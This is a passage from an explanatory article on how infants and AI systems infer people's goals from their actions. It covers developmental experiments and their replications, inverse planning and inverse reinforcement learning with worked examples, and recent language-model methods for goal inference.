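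A better-known experiment on imitation has held up less well. In 2002 György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 14-month-olds a woman who switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some of the babies saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her do it while holding a blanket around herself with both hands, which gave her a reason to use her head. A week later, 9 of the 13 babies who had seen her with her hands free used their heads, compared with only 3 of the 14 others. The researchers inferred that the babies had, in effect, reasoned that if she could have used her hands and didn't, using her head must have some advantage.

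But all the babies in both groups also touched the lamp with their hands, and a difference between 9 of 13 and 3 of 14 can easily have other causes. According to the Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking*, researchers in Leipzig repeated the experiment and concluded that distraction probably caused the difference. Babies who are looking at the unusual sight of a woman wrapped in a blanket may miss what she does with her head.

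Toddlers also act on the goals they see in others. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello put 24 children aged 18 months in ten situations in which a man needed help. He might drop a clothes peg while hanging up washing and reach for it in vain, or walk into a closed cupboard with his arms full. In the control version of the peg task, he threw the peg down on purpose. Twenty-two of the children helped at least once without any reward, usually within ten seconds, before he had looked at them or mentioned the problem. In six of the ten situations, they helped clearly more often than in the matching control.

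Younger children seem to understand more about what people want than they can use. In experiments published in 2015, 14-month-olds noticed which of two toys a person wanted. When she couldn't reach either toy and asked for help, they responded to her but didn't reliably give her the one she wanted.

### Five explanations

Several theories can account for most of these results, so researchers look for cases in which the predictions differ.

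| Explanation | What the observer relies on | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency rule (Gergely and Csibra) | Agents take the most efficient route to their goals | Babies see goals in anything that moves efficiently, before they understand beliefs |
| Naive utility calculus (Jara-Ettinger and colleagues) | Agents act when the reward is worth the cost | Observers can tell how much somebody wants a thing from the effort she will make for it |
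| Theory of mind as a theory (Gopnik) | A theory of desires and beliefs, which the child revises like a scientist | Understanding changes in stages, and sooner for children who get better evidence |
| Simulation (Goldman, Gordon) | The observer's own mind, used as a model of the other person's | Experience of doing something helps children to understand it in others, and their mistakes are self-centred |
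| Shared intentionality (Tomasello) | A drive to share goals and attention | Humans differ from other apes mainly in joint activity and communication |

### Efficiency and value

In *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), Gergely Csibra and György Gergely use the riddle of why the chicken crossed the road to show what the efficiency rule leaves out. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its result, while "It wanted to be on the other side" explains it by a state of mind. They argue that one-year-olds use only the first kind of explanation, and that children later extend it into the second.

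On this account, a baby needs to track the action, the goal and the physical obstacles. She can work out any one of these from the other two, so if a circle jumps as it passes a screen, she could guess that the screen hides an obstacle. She doesn't need to think about what the circle knows. In a kitchen, an observer with only this rule would expect the resident to go straight to the saucepan when the kettle is broken, even if nobody had told the resident it was broken.

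The efficiency rule compares ways to reach a goal, but it can't explain why somebody chooses one goal over another or gives up. Julian Jara-Ettinger, Hyowon Gweon, Laura Schulz and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed the naive utility calculus in 2016 to cover these cases. They suggest that even young children assume people weigh rewards against costs.

In 2017 Shari Liu and colleagues tested the idea on ten-month-olds. An animated character jumped a medium barrier to get to one target but refused a high one. To get to another target it jumped a low barrier but refused the medium one. Its choices imply that

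value of the first target ≥ cost of the medium barrier > value of the second target.

The character had reached both targets equally often, so counting its visits wouldn't show which it preferred. The babies then saw it choose between the two targets with no barriers, and they looked longer when it chose the second one. The result was the same with gaps of different widths and ramps of different steepness, so the babies were probably tracking something like effort, not the height of a jump.

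Two-year-olds also use effort to judge character. In a 2015 study by Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz, two puppets refused to help with a task, and one was much better at it. Children thought the less able puppet was nicer. It had a better excuse, since helping would have taken it more effort.

### Theory or simulation

Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman hold that children have a succession of theories about the mind. Meltzoff describes a change from a theory with desires and intentions to one that also includes beliefs, which can be false. Children talk about what they want before they talk about what they think. *Theory of Mind in Childhood* (Poulin-Dubois, 2025) likewise describes gradual progress from understanding basic desires to understanding false beliefs.

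Children might pass through the same stages because each ability matures at its own time, so differences between cultures are better evidence that children build a theory of other people's minds. American and Australian children usually understand that two people can have different opinions before they understand that somebody who hasn't looked in a box doesn't know what is in it. Children in China and Iran usually learn these in the opposite order. A fixed timetable of maturation doesn't predict this difference, but a theory that children build from the conversations around them could.

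Simulation theorists think an observer imagines herself in the other person's place and works out what she would want or do. In Meltzoff's (2005) version, babies can imitate early on and so come to see other people as "like me". He thinks imitation and understanding other minds are causally related, but notes that others, such as Tomasello, think understanding intentions comes first.

Two training studies support a role for babies' own experience in reading others' intentions. In 2005 Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham gave some three-month-olds, who can't yet pick things up, mittens with Velcro that stuck to toys. After a few minutes of practice, these babies responded to another person's reach as older babies had in Woodward's experiment, while babies who hadn't practised did not. In 2008 Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks let 12-month-olds wear a blindfold. These babies then stopped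 following the "gaze" of a blindfolded adult, while babies without this experience still turned to look where her head pointed.

Mirror neurons are often cited as the mechanism for simulation. In the 1990s, Giacomo Rizzolatti's group in Parma found neurons in macaque monkeys that fire both when the monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so. Some fire even if a screen hides the end of the grasp, as long as the monkey knows there is an object behind it. Others respond differently to the same grasp depending on whether the hand then brings food to the mouth or puts it in a container. These cells therefore carry information about goals as well as movements.

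The firing of mirror neurons doesn't show that a monkey, or a person, relies on them to understand the goal of an action. Csibra has suggested that the brain may work out the goal some other way and then use its motor areas to predict the movements. In a 2007 experiment, Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Cecilia Heyes trained people to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and the other way round. Afterwards, their hand muscles responded to the sight of a moving finger in the reverse of the usual way, so at least some mirroring depends on what people have learned to do. In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported that five people born without arms recognised and interpreted hand actions about as well as other people did, even though they had never been able to perform those actions.

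Simulation also has trouble explaining how babies interpret the circles and boxes, since babies have no experience of being shapes. The strongest form of the theory, that people can understand only what they can do, is probably wrong. Simulation may still help, especially when the observer has to guess someone's feelings or tastes.

### Sharing a goal

Tomasello's theory starts by comparing children with apes. He and his colleagues argued in 2005 that great apes understand the basics of intentional action but lack the motivation to share goals and attention with others. In Warneken and Tomasello's 2006 study, three young chimpanzees handed a person objects she couldn't reach, though they didn't help in more complicated situations. In another 2006 experiment, an adult played a two-player game with a child or a chimpanzee, then suddenly stopped. Every child tried at least once to get the adult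 to start again, but no chimpanzee did.

The theory is mostly about what people do with the goals they have recognised, so it is compatible with any of the other theories. It also bears on how much information a learner can get, because a person who is willing to share a goal will point, demonstrate and explain, and a learner who expects this can interpret a pointing finger as help. But the species compared also differed in upbringing, since the children had grown up among humans who played such games with them, and even chimpanzees raised by people have a different history.

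### Do babies prefer helpers?

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published evidence that babies do more than recognise goals. Babies watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill and fail. One character then pushed it up, and another pushed it down. When the babies could reach for one of the two characters, all 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper.

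In 2012, Damian Scarf and colleagues offered a simpler explanation for babies' preference for the helper in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* The climber bounced at the top of the hill, and babies may simply like whichever character they saw with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the direction of the climber's gaze mattered, since babies preferred the helper when the climber looked up the hill, which made its goal clear.

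Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the effect. In an earlier study, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper after watching a puppet show about opening a box. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) tried twice to replicate this preference in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, and failed both times. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper.

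The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same experiment together. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 babies between 5.5 and 10.5 months old in 37 laboratories, and 567 of them provided usable data. When the climber was a character with a goal, 49% chose the helper. When an inanimate object took the climber's place, 56% chose the character that had pushed it up. Neither figure differs reliably from 50%.

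This result makes it unlikely that babies of this age have a strong preference for helpers in the hill experiment. They may still understand what the climber wants, because a baby can see that without caring who helped. The findings on reaching and efficient paths don't depend on a preference for helpers. Several laboratories have obtained them with their own variations, but no project this large has tested them.

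### Do toddlers understand false beliefs?

In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy who puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it. They then asked the children where the boy would look for it when he came back. Most three-year-olds name the place where the chocolate really is, while most five-year-olds name the cupboard. A 2001 analysis of 178 studies found this shift in many countries, so it is among the most reliable results in the field.

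Since 2005 many researchers have argued that young children fail false-belief tests because of the question they are asked, and that their looking behavior shows an earlier understanding. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a woman reached into a box that she had no reason to think contained her toy. In 2007 Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Csibra reported in *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds* that 25-month-olds looked at the place where an actor with a false belief was about to search. More than 30 papers eventually reported similar evidence from children under two or slightly older.

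The 2007 result has not replicated well. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce it with 48 two- to three-year-olds, and again with 78 children aged 25 months. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), who included two of the original researchers, showed the original films to 160 toddlers. Only about half looked at the right place even when they didn't need to consider the actor's beliefs. So the films were a poor test, and failing it is only weak evidence that a toddler doesn't understand beliefs.

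ManyBabies therefore made a new film, in which one cartoon character chases another, and checked in pilot studies that toddlers anticipated where the chaser would go. They then tested whether toddlers distinguish a chaser who knows where the other character is from one who doesn't, which is an easier question than whether toddlers understand false beliefs. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025 preprint) reports that 703 adults clearly made this distinction, but 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not.

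Results with other methods are mixed. Hirshkowitz and Rutherford (2021), in *Longer looking to agent with false belief at 7 but not 6 months of age*, found that seven-month-olds distinguish agents with true and false beliefs. Grazzani (2026) found no significant difference in 50 toddlers aged 20 to 24 months on a harder task about an object with two identities. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, reports that 27-month-olds distinguish the words "know" and "think" and prefer to rely on a speaker who knows.

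There is much better evidence that babies understand goals than that they understand beliefs. This fits Csibra and Gergely's proposal that understanding of goals comes first, and Gopnik's account of children moving through a succession of theories. It would be harder to reconcile with the view that babies have a complete theory of mind.

### Is the skill learned or built in?

Children who can read other people's goals need very little evidence to do so. Meltzoff's toddlers needed three failed attempts and 20 seconds to work out what an unfamiliar adult wanted to do with an unfamiliar object. It is harder to say how much experience children need to develop this skill. A six-month-old has been awake for roughly 1,500 hours and has spent many of them watching people reach for things, so an ability that appears at six months could still be learned.

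Younger babies are therefore more informative. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, finds that infants can infer the goals of reaches they can't yet perform. In a 2019 study by Liu, Neon Brooks and Elizabeth Spelke, three-month-olds with no mitten practice expected a person to reach efficiently, as long as the object changed when the hand touched it. The mittens may therefore have helped babies notice a goal they could already represent. These results favour some innate structure, such as the agent system in Spelke's account of core knowledge, although even three-month-olds have had some time to learn by watching.

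Babies also seem to assume that a single mind is consistent. In an experiment by Olivier Mascaro and Ágnes Kovács that Central European University summarised in 2026, infants saw one hand take items until another hand blocked it. They were surprised if both hands turned out to belong to the same person. The university presents this as a core intuition rather than something children learn slowly. The experiment shows that the assumption appears early, but babies could still have learned it by noticing that people rarely obstruct themselves.

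Understanding beliefs depends much more on experience. Deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign fluently often pass the chocolate test years late, while deaf children who grow up with fluent signers pass it at the usual age. Roby (2018) found that 2.5-year-olds whose parents used more words such as "think" and "understand" did better on one eye-movement measure of belief understanding. This is a correlation, and those parents could differ in other ways, but it is consistent with the evidence from deaf children.

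In 2023 Gala Stojnić and colleagues showed simple animations of moving shapes to 11-month-olds and to neural networks trained on many similar animations. The babies expected the shapes to pursue objects rather than places and to take efficient routes, but the networks didn't share these expectations. The networks were small by current standards and had learned only from such animations, so the study leaves open whether a larger system could learn the same expectations from ordinary video.

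## Computing a person's goal from their actions

A guest can tell at once from the tea tin that the resident wants tea, but a robot has to calculate it. Most current methods use inverse planning, which looks for the goal that would make the person's actions sensible, whereas ordinary planning looks for sensible actions given a goal.

### Two shops

Suppose the kettle is broken and the resident goes out to buy a drink. A near shop, 1 minute away, sells coffee. A far shop, 3 minutes away in the same direction, sells tea. The drink she wants is worth 4 to her, the other is worth 1, and each minute of walking subtracts 1. The robot watches from the window. Based on her past outings, it assigns a probability of 0.2 to her wanting tea.

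| | Near shop (coffee) | Far shop (tea) |
|---|---|---|
| She wants coffee | 4 − 1 = 3 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| She wants tea | 1 − 1 = 0 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a goal g after the robot has seen an action a:

P(g | a) = P(a | g) · P(g) / Σ P(a | g′) · P(g′),

where the sum runs over all the goals she might have. P(g) is the prior. P(a | g) is the probability that somebody with that goal would act this way, so it requires a theory of how people choose. The usual theory is that people tend to choose the better option but sometimes don't:

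P(a | g) = exp(b · U(a, g)) / Σ exp(b · U(a′, g)).

U is the value of an action in the table above, and the sum runs over the actions available to her. b represents her rationality. When b = 0, she picks a shop at random, regardless of what she wants. When b is large, she almost always picks the better one.

The robot sees her walk past the near shop. If she wants tea, the far shop is better by 1, so she walks past the near one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵇ). If she wants coffee, the far shop is worse by 5, so the probability is 1/(1 + e⁵ᵇ).

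| Rationality b | Chance of passing if she wants tea | Chance of passing if she wants coffee | Probability of tea after she passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.007 | 0.96 |

At b = 1, seeing her pass the near shop once raises the robot's probability from 0.2 to 0.96. At b = 0.2, the robot would have to see this on seven outings to become as sure, assuming her favourite drink stays the same. The number of observations a learner needs therefore depends on the person as much as on the method.

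Setting b very high can also mislead the robot. At b = 5, the robot would expect a coffee drinker to walk past the near shop about once in 70 billion outings. If it saw her do so, it would rule out coffee as her goal, even if she had only been daydreaming.

The robot learns much less from seeing the person enter the near shop than from seeing her pass it. At b = 1, seeing her enter lowers the probability that she wants tea only from 0.20 to 0.06, because a tea drinker gains just 1 by walking on and settles for coffee on 27% of her outings.

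The calculation so far assumes that she knows both shops are open. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she believes the near shop is closed, in which case walking to it is worth −1 to her. The robot now has four combinations of wish and belief to compare. When she walks past the near shop, the robot updates its estimates of both her wish and her belief. The probability that she wants tea is now 0.85 instead of 0.96, and the probability that she thinks the near shop is closed rises from 0.10 to 0.22.

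### Comparing the calculation with people's judgments

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed that people do something like this when they watch others act. Their model inferred where a figure in a simple animation was going and predicted what it would do when the obstacles changed. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, then ran two experiments, one on people's judgments of a figure's goal while it is still moving and one on their judgments of what its goal was at an earlier moment.

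The best-known version is in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009). Adults watched figures move through simple mazes that contained several possible goals, and judged which goal the figure was heading for. The researchers compared these judgments with models that allowed different kinds of goals. In one model the figure had a single fixed goal, in another its goal could change on the way, and in a third it could have a stop to make before its final goal. A simpler model used only the latest movement. People's judgments fitted approximately rational inference, but no one kind of goal suited every experiment, so observers seem to adjust their assumptions about goals to the situation.

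Mazes in which the figure sees everything can't show how people infer beliefs. In 2017 Chris Baker, Julian Jara-Ettinger, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum published a study that used films of a student choosing between food trucks on a campus. The trucks can move, and buildings hide some of the parking places. Suppose the student walks past one truck, sees a second round the corner, and comes back to buy lunch at the first. Observers infer that the student's favourite is a third truck, which isn't there, and that the student thought it might be round the corner. A model that assumes the student always knows where the trucks are can't explain the walk to the corner.

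Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, say that hand-built models of this kind account well for the judgments in the food-truck study. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* says that similar models can also closely match how observers infer costs, habits and intelligence, and that a single observed action can change an observer's estimate.

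These fits measure how well the model agrees with people, not how accurately it infers wishes, because the student in the films has no real ones. The films also contain very few possible goals, all of which the researchers had listed in advance.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

The two-shop calculation chooses between two goals. Often the observer wants to know how much somebody cares about several things at once, such as time, noise and money. Estimating the reward function that a person's behaviour appears to serve is called inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for it in 2000. They assumed that the observed behaviour was the best possible and searched for rewards that would make it so. (Many different rewards usually pass that test.)

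People don't always take the best route. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues published the maximum entropy method, which allows for this. It assumes that a person takes a route with probability proportional to exp(total reward of the route), and otherwise assumes as little as possible about the person. This is the choice rule from the two-shop example applied to whole routes, with b included in the size of the rewards.

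Suppose the resident can walk to the station along a noisy street in 2 minutes or by a quiet way in 5, and takes the noisy street on 2 days out of 10. Each minute costs her 1, and the learner has to find the weight w of the noise. It starts with w = 0. A person who didn't mind noise would take the noisy street on 95% of days, far more than 20%, so w has to fall. The size of each correction is proportional to

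observed share − predicted share = 0.20 − 0.95 = −0.75.

The learner adjusts w and predicts again until the two shares agree, at w ≈ −4.4. This means the noise bothers the walker about as much as 4.4 extra minutes of walking.

Each time the learner adjusts the weights, it must predict again what a person with those weights would do, which means solving a planning problem. This is trivial with two routes. But in a town laid out as a square grid, there are 184,756 shortest routes between corners ten blocks apart in each direction, and the learner needs a probability for every street. Efficient algorithms avoid listing the routes, but they still have to work through the whole map. Planning also requires knowing where the streets lead, so the learner needs a model of the environment before it can infer anything about the person.

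People appear to infer goals this way too. In *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, participants watched a virtual predator and worked out which features of the environment it preferred. An inverse reinforcement learning model that used a model of the environment explained their inferences. Participants learned both the predator's habits and how much weight it gave each feature, which let them predict its behaviour in new places.

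The weights help predict what the resident will do in another town. If the quiet route there takes seven minutes longer than the noisy one, the learned weight predicts that she will take the noisy route on 93% of days. Someone who had only copied her habit of avoiding noisy streets would expect her to take the quiet route.

### Language models that propose the goals

In all these examples, a person wrote down the possible goals beforehand. No list covers everything the resident might want in a real kitchen, and any goal left off the list has a prior of zero. Language models are trained on text that describes most things people want, so several recent methods use one to write the list.

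*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a version of inverse planning called LAIP. A language model generates about 20 hypotheses about a person's preferences. For each hypothesis, it reasons from the person's situation to estimate how likely they are to take each action. After the person acts, the program updates the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule.

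One test of LAIP involves an agent looking for lunch. From its starting point, the agent can see that a Chinese restaurant is open. It walks two rooms further to where it can see the Japanese restaurant, finds that closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The right inference is that it likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. LAIP, using GPT-4o, assigned this hypothesis a probability of 48%. GPT-4o assigned it 1% when asked directly and 12% when told to go through LAIP's steps in a single answer. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent turned back anyway, LAIP assigned the hypothesis 0.3%.

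Much of the benefit comes from leaving the arithmetic to ordinary code. When the language model had to apply Bayes' rule itself, GPT-4o did as well as before, but smaller models such as Gemma 2 did much worse.

In a less artificial test, LAIP inferred the food preferences of Alice, a simulated office worker who likes Thai and Indian food. In three of four scenes, she ate something else because she was ill or had little choice. LAIP assigned a probability of 37% to her true preferences. The same language model without LAIP's steps assigned them only 5%. It assigned 62% to the hypothesis that she likes plain or comforting food, because it counted her meals without accounting for what else she could have eaten.

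LIRAS, the system that Ying and colleagues built, relies less on the language model. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model by 2025 standards, translates the written rules of a scene into a formal description, lists what the agent might want and what it can see, and reads the positions of objects from the pictures. A separate program does all the planning and Bayesian inference. The researchers measured the correlation between the system's answers and people's, where 1 would be perfect agreement, on the food-truck films, on films of an astronaut who crosses difficult ground to collect packages, and on mazes in which a player needs keys to reach a gem.

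| What people judged | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | OpenAI o3 alone | Flash writes the model, then answers | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Astronaut: value of the packages | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Astronaut: effort of the ground | 0.02 | 0.80 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Mazes, usual rules | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
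| Mazes, reusable keys | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The last two columns use the same kind of written model of the scene and differ only in what does the inference. Flash can write a description that a planner can use, but it can't infer what follows from that description. On the mazes, LIRAS agrees with people about as well as one half of the participants agrees with the other half.

But the experiments suited the method, because the instructions spelled out the rules and every possible action, and the scenes were grids that Flash could read one cell at a time. Flash also made errors when it wrote the models, so the researchers had it try again until the program ran. A real kitchen has no written rules, and Ying and colleagues say that their system can't yet infer them from common sense as people do.

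### Other people as programs

Inverse planning assumes that a person is weighing options, but people do many things by routine. Someone who waits at a red light and then crosses isn't comparing the values of crossing and waiting. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a person as a short program. Its method, ROTE, gives a language model a record of someone's movements and prompts it to write many Python programs that could have produced those movements. Shorter programs are preferable because a simple rule is more likely to carry over to new cases.

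Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others, so that one wrong prediction doesn't eliminate a program. With six possible actions and an ε of 0.1, the predicted action has a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.02, a ratio of 45. If two programs start out equally likely, and one predicts 18 of 20 steps correctly and the other 15, the odds in favor of the first become 45³, or about 91,000 to 1. Twenty observed steps are therefore enough to choose between programs, provided that a good one is among the candidates.

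In one experiment, ten people acted out ten routines in a grid world with coloured blocks, such as patrolling or collecting all the blocks of one colour. Another 25 people saw the first 20 steps of a recording and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted the actors' next step about as accurately as these people, and more accurately than a neural network trained on recorded behaviour, a language model that predicted the action directly, and AutoToM, which combines a language model with inverse planning. ROTE was better than people at predicting repetitive patterns such as moving in an L-shape, but people were much better at predicting the actions of someone patrolling clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

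The programs still predicted better than these other methods when the researchers moved a scripted agent to a new map and gave ROTE no new observations. Running a finished program also takes almost no time, whereas the other language-model methods generate new text for every step they predict.

ROTE also did best in a simulated household, but language models, not people, did the chores there, and ROTE only had to predict which of 19 tools they would use next. Jha and colleagues found that forcing ROTE to describe behaviour as a fixed set of states made it worse in this household, and they suggest that ordinary inverse planning may suit such cases better. ROTE's programs also predict only actions, not goals. A program describing the resident's mornings would therefore fail when the kettle broke, just as a record of her movements would.

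### Learning a chore from one to three demonstrations

Robots usually learn a task by imitating hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, and they can still fail in a new room or with different objects. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) argue in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* that more demonstrations won't solve this, because a demonstration shows what somebody did in one scene but not why. Their robot tries to infer the reason in four steps.

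1. It reconstructs the objects in the scene and their positions from the recording.
2. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, proposes several explanations. Each is a small program that turns any scene into goals, an order of steps and constraints, such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order".
3. A planner scores each program by how sensible the demonstration would have been if the program were the person's real intention.
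4. The vision-language model sees the scores and the reasons for them, and revises its proposals. After a few rounds, the robot keeps the best program and uses it to plan from scratch in a new scene.

The third step needs a planner because an action is informative only in comparison with what the person could have done instead. If she carries a mug to the coaster by way of the sink, her route suggests that she had something to do at the sink only if a shorter one was available. The planner therefore also looks for other ways to reach each proposed goal and estimates how much effort they take.

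The planner also has to favor precise explanations, or it would always choose the vaguest one. Suppose that only 2% of the easy ways to put a mug on a coaster keep it upright throughout. An upright path then has a probability of 0.02 if the person wanted only to put the mug on the coaster, and close to 1 if she also wanted to keep it upright. One demonstration therefore shifts the odds towards "keep it upright" by a factor of about 50.

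Zandonati and colleagues tested the method on 35 tasks in a flat simulated world and on four long chores with a real robot arm. Each demonstration of a chore lasted two to four minutes.

| | One demonstration | Three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Real arm: intention inferred correctly | 3 of 4 tasks | 3 of 4 tasks |
| Real arm: right plan in new scenes | 42% | 57% |
| Simulated spatial tasks: success in new scenes | 30% | 59% |
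| The same spatial tasks without the planner's scores | 19% | 22% |

Without the planner's scores, the vision-language model never found the right intention in the four real chores, and with three demonstrations its plans succeeded in only 10% of new scenes. In the simulated tasks, more demonstrations also helped only slightly when nothing checked the explanations against them. Success fell to 24% when the simulated tasks also involved counting or conditions such as "if there is a triangle, move the circles". People also found some of the simulated tasks hard. With three demonstrations, the method inferred more intentions correctly than people did with one.

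Four chores are too few to show how often the robot will understand a new one. The 57% also measures whether the planned behaviour was right, and the real arm failed in further attempts because it missed or dropped objects. The planner's only actions are picking up, moving and putting down objects, so the robot can't infer an intention that involves pouring or wiping.

A demonstration here replaces a lot of data about the task, but the robot also relies on a vision-language model trained on vast numbers of images and texts, a planner with built-in knowledge of grasping, and a graphics processor to try out many movements for each explanation.

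### Language and video models on their own

The evidence is mixed on whether a large model can reliably tell what the resident wants when asked directly, without a planner. Most of that evidence concerns older, weaker models than those now available.

By 2023 language models had begun to pass written versions of the false-belief tests psychologists give to children. In one standard story, a bag holds popcorn but its label says chocolate, and the model is asked what somebody who reads the label believes is inside. When Tomer Ullman changed small details of such stories, for example by making the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that the person expected chocolate. Gelpí and colleagues cite this and a similar study as evidence that the models had learned shortcuts that work on the standard stories.

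The LAIP paper also reports results on a harder test, MMToM-QA, in which a person searches an apartment and the model has to say what they are looking for. People answered 74.0% of these questions correctly, GPT-4 alone 34.0%, and GPT-4 inside LAIP 67.5%. Each question has two possible answers, so GPT-4 alone did worse than chance. It did worst on questions in which the person learns something during the search and changes plans, answering 2.7% correctly, compared with 80.4% for LAIP. But when the person held a false belief, LAIP answered only 46.6% correctly, compared with 76.7% for people.

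Ying and colleagues tested for the same weakness more recently, using mazes in which they kept the pictures and changed the rules. In one maze, the player walks towards a key in the top right corner. If each key opens only one door, people think the player wants gem B, since closer keys would have worked for the other gems. When the instructions say that a key can open several doors, people find gem A just as likely. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, still chose only B. Over all the mazes with reusable keys, its agreement with people fell from 0.73 to 0.52. On three other variations, including one in which keys open doors of a different colour, it agreed with people as well as it had under the usual rules, or slightly better. So o3 could usually take a new rule into account, which GPT-3.5 could not do with a transparent bag. Newer models may do better, as they did on unfamiliar games.

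In *IntentVLM*, Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) trained a video-language model with 4 billion parameters on questions about people's intentions in short clips, such as why a man is pointing at a screen. It chose the right answer out of five on 85.2% of the test questions, compared with 78.5% for people. This doesn't show that it understands intentions better than people do, because it was trained on thousands of questions from the same collection. The wording of the questions and answers also evidently contains strong clues, since an earlier GPT model that never saw the videos got 51.6%, when guessing would give 20%.

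Rahimi and colleagues also removed the five answers and asked the models to describe the intention in their own words, which is closer to what a robot in a kitchen would have to do. On the test set, the descriptions scored under 20 out of 100 on the main measure of words shared with the correct ones. Word overlap is a crude measure, since "make tea" and "prepare a hot drink" share no words. Their two-stage method, in which one model proposes goals and a second chooses among them, beat models trained to answer directly by about 5 points, but it did no better on the test set than a model with no extra training.

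A person can also tell the robot what she wants, but the robot must still find the intention behind her words. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, translated requests through a series of languages and back into English to change the phrasing but keep the meaning. They then measured how much of the variation in a model's answers came from what the user wanted, from phrasing, and from chance. Among the five Llama and Gemma models they tested, the larger ones generally responded more to what the user wanted, but the gains were often small and varied between subjects such as health and travel. The larger models were also more sensitive to phrasing. The test measures consistency, so a model that misunderstood a request in the same way every time would still do well on it.

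## Why actions alone do not settle what a person wants

To infer what a person wants from her actions, a robot has to assume something about how wants lead to behaviour. When the resident walked past the coffee shop, the robot concluded that she probably wanted tea because it assumed that she usually picks the option she prefers and knows which shops are open. Under other assumptions, the same walk would support other conclusions.

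Suppose the robot watches her for a year and finds that she passes the coffee shop on 73% of her outings. Each explanation in the table predicts exactly that figure. As before, the near shop is 1 minute away, the far one is 3, and b is her rationality.

| Explanation | Value of near shop (coffee) | Value of far shop (tea) | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants tea (worth 4, coffee 1; each minute costs 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
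| She prefers coffee (4, tea 3) but believes the near shop is shut | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| She wants coffee (4, tea 1) and enjoys walking (+2 a minute) | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| She wants coffee (4, tea 1; each minute costs 1) and chooses badly | 3 | −2 | −0.2 |

A negative b describes someone who tends to pick the worse option. She might walk on, lost in thought, and remember the coffee only when she reaches the tea shop.

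A second year of watching wouldn't show which explanation is right, because all four predict the same 73%. A robot can use any of them to predict her walks, but it can't use just any of them to choose a drink to bring her at home, because it should bring tea under one explanation and coffee under the other three.

### Different rewards, same best behaviour

The ambiguity remains even if the resident knows everything and never makes a mistake. Suppose she can be on the sofa or in the kitchen, and each minute she either stays or moves. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, all three reward functions below make it best to go to the kitchen and stay there.

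| Move | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the sofa | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sofa to kitchen | 0 | 9 | −180 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Kitchen to sofa | 0 | −10 | 200 |

Under A, she likes being in the kitchen. Under B, she likes arriving and hates leaving, but gets nothing from being there. Under C, she gets a large reward for leaving, but first takes a penalty almost as large for entering.

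Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe the family to which these rewards belong. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for every move from s to s′:

new reward = old reward + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

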